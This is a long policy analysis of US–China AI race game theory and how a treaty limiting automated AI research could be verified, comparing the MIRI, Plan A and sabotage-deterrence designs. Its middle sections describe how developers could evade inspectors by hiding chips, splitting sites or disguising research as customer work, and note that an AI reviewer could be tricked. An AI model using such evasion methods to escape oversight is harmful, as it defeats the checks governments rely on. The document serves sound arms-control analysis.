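If Trump and Xi agreed to limit frontier research, each government would have to decide, month after month, whether to keep the promise. The usual argument is that neither would. If China races, an American slowdown gives China the lead, and if China slows down, the United States can win by racing. The United States is therefore better off racing either way, and the same reasoning applies to China. Trump stated the premise of this argument when he said "Whoever wins with AI wins" while playing down the need for a slowdown, as ABC News reported.

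The argument leaves out any danger from the technology itself. Once that danger counts for enough, racing may stop being the better choice.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work extends it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

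A team receives 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases in which it wins. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

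$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(or $s=1$ if the formula gives more than 1). The table sets $\mu = 1$ in the model's formulas, so a team could make up for even the largest capability deficit by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams, $e=1$ | Two teams, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% risk of disaster | 0% | 80% |
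| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In every row, halving the enmity lowers the risk and adding three teams raises it, although extra teams can reduce the risk when information is private and $\mu$ is high. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know the least, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to get ahead.

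That result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, publishing capabilities makes a race safer if rivals learn that they are far apart, but more dangerous if they learn that they are close. On balance, races are safer when capabilities are public rather than private, unless small leads are very decisive. The paper cites Albert Einstein's remark after the war that he would have done nothing for the American atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

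Greater openness between Washington and Beijing could reduce or raise the risk, depending on how close the two countries are in AI development and whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A government that has signed an agreement can either slow down or race, which is a simpler choice than Armstrong's teams face. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each choice makes sense. The study concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military work.

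The country that builds AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one country races, the slower one still has a chance $x$ of coming first, which is less than half. If either of them races, both suffer an expected loss $d$ from accidents, misuse or war. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > d$$

If $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.25$, the left side is 2. The table shows what one country can expect when the danger is below 2 and when it is above 2.

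| Situation | Payoff if $d=1$ | Payoff if $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6 | 6 |
| This country races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| This country slows down alone | 3 | 1 |

When the danger is 1, each country does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3). In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down.

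With a danger of 3, a country whose rival slows down scores 6 by slowing down too and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the country scores 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A government in a stag hunt needs reassurance that the other side will slow down. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties, because reassurance only makes cheating more attractive.

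The RAND model assumes that one country racing is enough to create the full danger, so a country gains no safety by slowing down alone. If a second racer added more than 2 to the expected loss in this example, a country would do better to slow down even if its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this case and for one in which only the leader slows down.

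| What the governments believe | Game | Result without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coming first is worth more than the danger that racing adds | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| The danger outweighs the prize, but one racer is enough to cause it | Stag hunt | Both slow down if they trust each other; otherwise both race |
| The danger is great and a second racer adds a lot to it | Slowing down pays in any case | Both slow down |
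| The leader fears the danger most; the follower still hopes to win | Lopsided | The leader slows down and the follower races |

Roussel and colleagues find that the countries race when they are nearly level, unless they greatly fear a catastrophe. The researchers think this fear is growing, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But voters' fears are weak evidence of what a government believes, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

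In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, should see the race as a stag hunt. If the advantage would be that large, a rival that saw itself losing might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. A well-informed government should therefore prefer that nobody races.

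This argument has more force against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage than against a government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and army gradually, which may be how many officials see it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and losing control of AI is a later one. However, it measures a country's security only by its own capability and its rival's, which leaves out the danger of losing control that could change the game. When Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to another RAND model, cooperation becomes possible.

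### Who stops first

Some company heads talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why wanting the same thing might not be enough to get it. They model two firms that can each stop for good, and think the model may also apply to states.

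If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly, or if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop, racing forever can become self-sustaining. When trust is low enough, racing forever is the only outcome. Faster detection can do harm at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof, so both may wait. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster.

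*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can speed up or slow down while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

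People may race even when caution would serve them better. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback. Players' taste for risk only partly explained who made those choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. Officials with advisers and more time might choose differently. But a real AI accident could also hurt the rival, so a government that cared mainly about its relative position would have less reason for caution than these players had.

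### How likely detection has to be

An agreement can survive a prisoner's dilemma if cheating is a bad bet. Let $g$ be what a government gains by racing secretly if nobody notices in time, $c$ what it loses if the other side catches it, and $q$ the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$(1-q)\,g < q\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{g}{g+c}$$

With $g=2$ and $c=3$, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.4, because at 0.4 the cheater expects to gain $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and to lose $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. If the prize triples to 6, or the penalty instead falls to 1, the chance of detection has to exceed two in three. Both governments have to pass the test, each with its own $g$ and $c$.

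Negotiators can therefore try to reduce what a country would gain by cheating, as well as improve inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours agreements that minimise how much the first country to defect increases its chance of winning. Raising the penalty for cheating is harder. No court can fine a superpower, so the main penalty is that the other side goes back to racing, which does little to deter a government that doesn't much mind a race.

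Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a joint pause in which the follower starts six months behind. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. So $g=0.7$, $c=1.5$, and the required chance of detection is about 32%. (The payoffs are illustrative.)

In Gan's example of a pause, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Inspections that take 31 months on average to find a violation would have a 32% chance of detecting the cheating within those 12 months. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. To keep the same chance of detection, inspectors would then have to find violations in about 15 months on average. Better monitoring costs more, and after about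 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months.

A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two-thirds of the time. If a single breakout would be intolerable, inspectors have to catch cheating much more often than this formula requires.

Abraham and colleagues point to another way in which time can weaken a promise. If two countries expect to deal with each other indefinitely, each can deter the other by threatening to race from then on. But once somebody builds AGI, there is no later round in which to carry out the threat. If racing and slowing down bring equal returns before that point, their formulas imply that the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below

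$$\frac{d}{(0.5-x)(A-B)}$$

This is one half in the example with $d=1$ and one in ten with $d=0.2$. A round here is the time one side needs to notice a violation and respond. Two governments might therefore keep a promise while AGI seems far away and break it when they think AGI is a year off, which is when a slowdown would matter most.

A fixed end date creates a similar problem. If both sides know which round is the last, each has reason to cheat in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments can avoid this by leaving the end date open or renewing the agreement early.

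### How far China is behind

Gan's follower starts six months behind, which is close to most estimates of China's lag, though these vary with the models and the test. Epoch AI compares the two countries' models on its capability index. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is also a measure of the gap between the countries. The Decoder reports results from CAISI, a testing centre in the US government's standards institute, and Business Today (2026) reports results from Stanford University's AI Index.

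| Comparison | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Best Chinese and best American model, March 2026 (Stanford) | 2.7% in score |
| Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
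| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |

Stanford concluded that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", while CAISI thought it was widening. The Decoder notes that independent measures show a roughly constant gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Developers have agendas too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it in July. An outside index ranked Kimi K3 third.

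China's public models probably trail American ones by about three to eight months. The American lead may be larger, since this estimate leaves out unreleased models. A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in capability. Seven months amount to about 8 index points if models improve by 14 points a year, and about 16 if they improve by 28. If progress accelerates, China could stay seven months behind while the capability gap grows.

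### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can use its lead to test models for longer, or to stop and wait. If the follower advanced entirely by its own research, a leader seven months ahead could halt for seven months before losing first place. Gan argues that the leader would have longer, because the follower also learns from the leader's published methods and models, and has less to learn as it gets closer. If $u$ is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader halts, then

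$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

With $u=4$, meaning that 80% of the follower's progress is borrowed, the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead allows a halt of about twelve months. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress is borrowed. Gan infers the share from estimates by the AI Futures Project.

Amodei wants an extra year or two. Even if Gan's ratio is right, a lead of 3 to 8 months would allow a delay of only 6 to 16 months, which would use up the entire US lead. A longer delay needs either Chinese restraint or a wider gap. Amodei asks for both when he calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In the September essay, he also says that pacing need not end the US lead.

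For Washington, the two demands are compatible. Chip controls protect the lead that gives the United States room to be cautious. They also reduce what China would gain by racing in secret, since with fewer chips it would catch up more slowly.

To Beijing, the package could look like a promise to stay behind. Suppose China has a 20% chance of coming first if both countries slow down and a 50% chance if it races while the United States waits, while racing alone would raise the American chance from 80% to 95%. With the earlier values of $A$ and $B$, racing alone gains China $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ and the United States $0.15 \times 8 = 1.2$. If both governments put the danger at 2, the United States would keep the agreement and China would break it (the lopsided game), even though they agree on how dangerous AI is.

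Some Chinese commentators already read American proposals this way. The columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times in July that Washington wanted global rules that would put other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and that it would make no concessions to China on chips or access to technology.

The leading country could offer the follower something in exchange for staying behind. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, though whether the bargain works depends on the size of the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Any offer to China would have to be something it values, and China has asked for access to chips, which Amodei's plan withholds. His position is coherent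 if chip controls are meant to give American companies more time, but it makes a bargain with Beijing harder.

### What the two sides say they want

In July Trump called AI "probably the biggest thing anybody's ever seen". In the RAND model's terms, he thinks $A-B$ is very large. Amodei gives a lot of weight to both the danger and the prize. He rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

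Several prominent Chinese figures have called for cooperation. In Munich in February, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had asked at Davos for official talks to resume. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes something close to a stag hunt, in which both countries become less secure if each seeks safety in a technological lead without shared guardrails. But she warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

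China may also care less about coming first. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of its central bank, said in June that the country's advantage lay in its factories and its many uses for AI, and had never been about building the largest model. If the government agrees, $A-B$ is smaller for China than for the United States, and China would lose less from a slowdown. Abraham and colleagues mention the same difference between the two countries. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

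These statements don't settle whether the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games each side gains if the other slows down and so has a reason to praise restraint. Decisions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. Beijing's delay of the H200 deliveries suggests that it will give up some speed to avoid dependence on the United States. Washington has given up chip revenue to slow China down. Neither government has yet given up any speed for safety.

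### Other countries and open models

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that a few countries hold most of the computing infrastructure and talent. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing could lead other countries to join the race. Open-weight models are three or four months behind the frontier, so another country could start from one of them without paying for the research that produced it. It would still need many chips, which the two governments could try to keep it from getting. If it got them, both governments would have a new reason to break their agreement.

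Openness about research can also weaken the motive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. They would slow to the same pace without a rule if every company published its findings immediately, because none of them could get ahead. The effect would be weaker in practice because real companies publish late and keep some research private. An American company that published everything would also help Chinese developers catch up, which would shrink the US lead and leave the United States less time for caution.

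China has its own reasons to keep releasing open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) links China's open AI strategy to its industrial dominance. In July China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and Cai says these countries must have a place in AI governance. A limit on open releases would therefore require China to give up business and possibly influence, as well as a chance to catch up. An agreement without such a limit would let everyone else keep advancing with whatever US and Chinese companies had already released.

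## How a limit would bind companies and be checked by the other side

Suppose Trump and Xi signed a clause barring any developer from using more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at once for automated AI research. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The limit covers the chips that run AI researchers and those that run their experiments. The number is invented, but the clause resembles the caps on research compute described earlier, which would slow progress more than a cap on single training runs.

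To have any effect, the clause would have to bind companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba. Each government would also need a way to check whether the other's companies were obeying it.

### From signature to a company's duty

The US Congress would probably have to pass a law to carry out the clause. That law would have to define automated AI research, put an agency in charge, make developers report how they use their chips, set penalties, and let inspectors into private data centres. There is little existing law to build on. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but it did not limit those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

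Such a law can take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, but it took until October 1998 for Congress to pass the law that lets officials seek a warrant when a chemical plant's owner refuses to admit inspectors. If the AI clause took as long, the best models would gain about 80 index points in the meantime, even at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

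The United States now has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

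Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the reported commitments as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." They include no limit on compute or automated research and give China no right to inspect anything.

That fits the administration's approach. In June, Trump had signed an executive order telling the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (EY, 2026, *Trump administration executive action alert*). At the Accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if it does, Congress or an agency would have to add the limit itself.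 The Accord could still help a little, because companies preparing for audits have to keep records that inspectors could later use.

Competition law makes it hard for the companies to fill the gap by making a deal among themselves. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue, but that wouldn't stop customers or smaller rivals from suing for three times their losses. A law that imposed the same cap on everyone would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors.

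Xi could probably bind Chinese companies much faster. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers certain services to the public, but they exempt models that a company uses only internally, so the clause would need a new rule in China too. Chinese ministries can issue one without a vote in the legislature. The government can also act less formally, as it did in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

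This power would also worry American negotiators. A government that can order a company to stop can also order it to continue in secret, and China has no independent courts or free press to expose this. An American president could set up a secret project too, but it would be harder to hide from Congress, the courts and the press.

### Two ways to cheat, six ways to check

A developer could break the clause by running research on hidden chips. It could also run research on chips that inspectors know about and claim that those chips are serving customers.

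Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: bringing new chips into monitored facilities, finding existing chips outside them, and making sure the monitored facilities obey the rules. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as dangerous projects need less compute.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets it exposes |
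|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many chips factories made and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Good for new chips, patchy for old ones | Customers and order sizes |
| Satellite images and power records | Large sites with heavy cooling or a steady load | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Satellites work now above about 10 megawatts; power records need the host's help | Few from images; businesses' electricity use from records |
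| Site inspections | How many chips a site has and whether they are running | Undeclared sites, and most of what the software does | Ready once governments agree on access | Hardware, layout and security |
| Recording workloads | Which programs ran and what they produced | Unmonitored chips, and research that looks like customer work | One to two years away | Training methods and customers' data |
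| Embedded evaluators | Plans, experiments and unreleased models | Anything the company withholds, and other sites | Under way at Anthropic | Potentially almost everything |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Quick to set up | Whatever the informant reveals |

### Chips and buildings

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all the processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Compute is therefore one of the most promising things to check, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to its destination.

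Chips that companies already have are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but matched only 15% of them to a particular site. Epoch AI was looking only for large data centres it could confirm from public sources, so governments could presumably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, ten times the cap in the example.

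One data centre with 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts and be hard to hide. Satellites can find much smaller ones. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four below that size. The larger sites stand out mainly because their cooling plants are unusually big for buildings of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

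A cheater would therefore split the chips among many sites. This would make a single large training run harder, because its chips constantly exchange data. Automated research would probably suffer less, since it consists largely of separate agents and experiments.

Electricity records could reveal a data centre's steady load, but only if the utilities cooperate. Even then, a 10-megawatt data centre can look much like a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if its owner tried to conceal it.

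Better methods make the search harder every year. If efficiency triples annually, work that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 10,000 in two years, which is near the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. In four years it will need about 1,000.

### The same chips, doing something else

A company may not need a hidden site to exceed a limit on research compute. Suppose it has a million H100-equivalents and uses 100,000 for research and 900,000 to serve customers. If it secretly moves another 100,000 from customers to research, it doubles its research compute without buying chips or putting up a building that would show in satellite images.

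Inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing. They could attach recorders to the network cables, pick a random sample of the recorded work, and rerun it on separate computers. If the rerun gave a different result, that would mean the company had lied about the program it was using.

The sample could be small. Let $x$ be the share of supposed customer work that is really research, $r$ the chance that inspectors recognise research when they look at it, and $k$ the number of random checks. The chance of catching the company at least once is

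$$1-(1-xr)^k$$

In the example, $x$ is 100,000 out of 900,000, or one-ninth. If inspectors always recognise research, 26 checks give them a 95% chance of finding some. If they recognise it only one time in ten, they need about 270 checks for the same chance, and if they can't recognise it at all, more checks don't help.

The hard part is telling AI research apart from customers' work. A customer's coding agent and an agent doing AI research for the company may run the same model and write similar code, so inspectors who reran the work could confirm its result but not its purpose. They would have to read what the agent was working on, which could expose customers' data and the company's best methods to a rival power.

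An AI reviewer could read the code and report only the breaches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks this among the most useful ways to monitor a declared company. Inspectors would still need proof that the reviewer checked everything it was supposed to and that the company hadn't tricked it. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation followed a stated program without revealing the data, but they need so much extra computing that inspectors could demand them only for a tiny sample of computations.

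The equipment for inspections isn't ready. For instance, inspectors might want to wipe a computer rack's memory regularly so that nobody could gradually train a new model in it. When Amodo Design tried to wipe a rack provably, the process took about a day and left a good deal of memory unwiped.

The cost seems manageable by comparison. Rodriguez and Cox, in a write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more.

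### Better methods leave few traces

Progress in methods can be harder to detect than either kind of cheating. According to Scher, researchers developed about half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

However, some methods pay off only at large scale, and a participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates that these methods account for about 90% of algorithmic progress. That is compatible with Scher's figure if a few ideas that need large experiments produce most of the gains. A cap on research compute would then slow most of the progress, even though inspectors would miss many individual discoveries.

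The example clause creates a further difficulty because it does not ban better methods, which people and AI systems under the cap could still discover. An unexpectedly capable model would be a reason to investigate but would not prove a breach. Scher adds that researchers can't yet predict well how capable a model should be from what went into it.

Inspectors might learn more by checking the code of each large training run for undeclared methods. A small hidden laboratory could still make discoveries, but its owners could not use them on the largest monitored clusters without revealing them.

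### People on the inside

Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he says the Accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

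Regulators have done comparable work in other industries. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

An evaluator inside the company might recognise disguised research that a machine would miss, but the evaluator depends on the company for access. For example, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute split, a check close to what the example clause would require. Beijing also has no obvious reason to trust an American nonprofit inside an American company, just as Washington has none to trust a Chinese institute inside Alibaba. To serve a treaty, the evaluators would need a duty to report to both governments or to a body both had chosen.

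Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding an undeclared project. Scher suggests rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families, which would matter especially to someone inside a secret state project.

The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a secret project. Suppose each person on the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that somebody reports it that year is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. If AI does most of the research and only 20 people are involved, the chance falls to 18%. In the previous section's simple examples, an 87% chance would be enough to deter a cheater, but an 18% chance would not. Real projects would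 also choose their staff for loyalty. Automation could therefore weaken whistleblowing, the check that needs the least new technology.

### Three complete designs

Several groups have written plans for restraining AI that include a limit, a way to check it and a response to violations. The table compares a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US–China deal in *AI 2040*, and a strategy that relies on threats instead of a treaty.

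| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A in *AI 2040* | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No large training runs and no research that leads towards superintelligence | A ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together | No agreed limit |
| Threshold | Ban above $10^{24}$ operations; approval and monitoring from $10^{22}$; no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | The current height of the ceiling | Whatever a rival sees as a bid for dominance |
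| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Joint audits of chip factories and data centres | Mainly espionage |
| Response to a violation | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | The other side finds out and can stop complying | Cyberattacks, then possibly physical attacks |

### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest design. The agreement would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, but people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The paper estimates that if the United States halted without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries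 halted, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

MIRI's limit on training, $10^{24}$ operations, is low. DeepSeek's R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$, so a company could not train another model on that scale. Other proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten set the ban as high as $10^{27}$, a thousand times MIRI's figure. If efficiency triples every year, a developer with $10^{24}$ operations could match what $10^{27}$ achieves today in a little over six years. This is why the draft also restricts research, although it describes this as normally a bad idea.

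The rule on small clusters shows how hard enforcement would be. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are far too few for a satellite to find. At the rate used earlier, they would take about 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations and five years to perform $10^{24}$. They would also be enough to develop about half of the innovations in Scher's comparison, so the ban on research would depend largely on people obeying it. Scher speculatively estimates that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

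Critics fear that governments could use such monitoring to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is near. Scher and colleagues also concede that there is no political will for the agreement at present, and they propose building up to it in stages. Because existing chips would remain in use, a country that openly left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before anybody could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories would extend the time it needed to perhaps a decade, but would be a far greater sacrifice.

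### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown", would let AI keep improving. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing.

*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the two governments would check each other. They would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them.

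At today's total, 1.5% is about 300,000 chips, three times the cap in the example clause. That would seriously breach a cap on research, but it matters less in Plan A, where the open projects have far more compute. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while researchers elsewhere use around 100 million.

The estimate of a decade depends on how much the hidden project can learn from everyone else. Plan A makes research public so that no company can conceal a dangerous discovery, but this also gives the hidden project better methods. Plan A therefore calls for most progress to come from adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily copy.

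A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* thinks the plan does too little to stop someone from discovering a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic would allow only researchers with security clearance to share advanced methods. *AI 2040* replies that the plan already slows such research and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Secrecy would also not solve the problem between governments, because if two governments both knew of such a method, either could use it without the other noticing.

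Others object to the monitoring itself. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules would cover specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each, not phones or laptops. That is a good answer for now, but it would fail if better methods let developers build frontier AI on ordinary computers.

The political objection is harder to answer, because inspectors can check whether each side is keeping a deal but can't make the deal attractive to both. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment.

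The deal might also end. Alexander considers this the greatest danger of going too slowly and thinks the two countries should get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, attack the data centre or its power supply. Fear of sabotage is supposed to keep each country from trying.

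The strategy doesn't require a signed agreement, new laws or trust, which is an advantage while both governments are unwilling to accept limits. It also gives each country a reason to let the other see that its projects are harmless. MIRI's draft includes a similar last resort, since it allows members to disrupt a project if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

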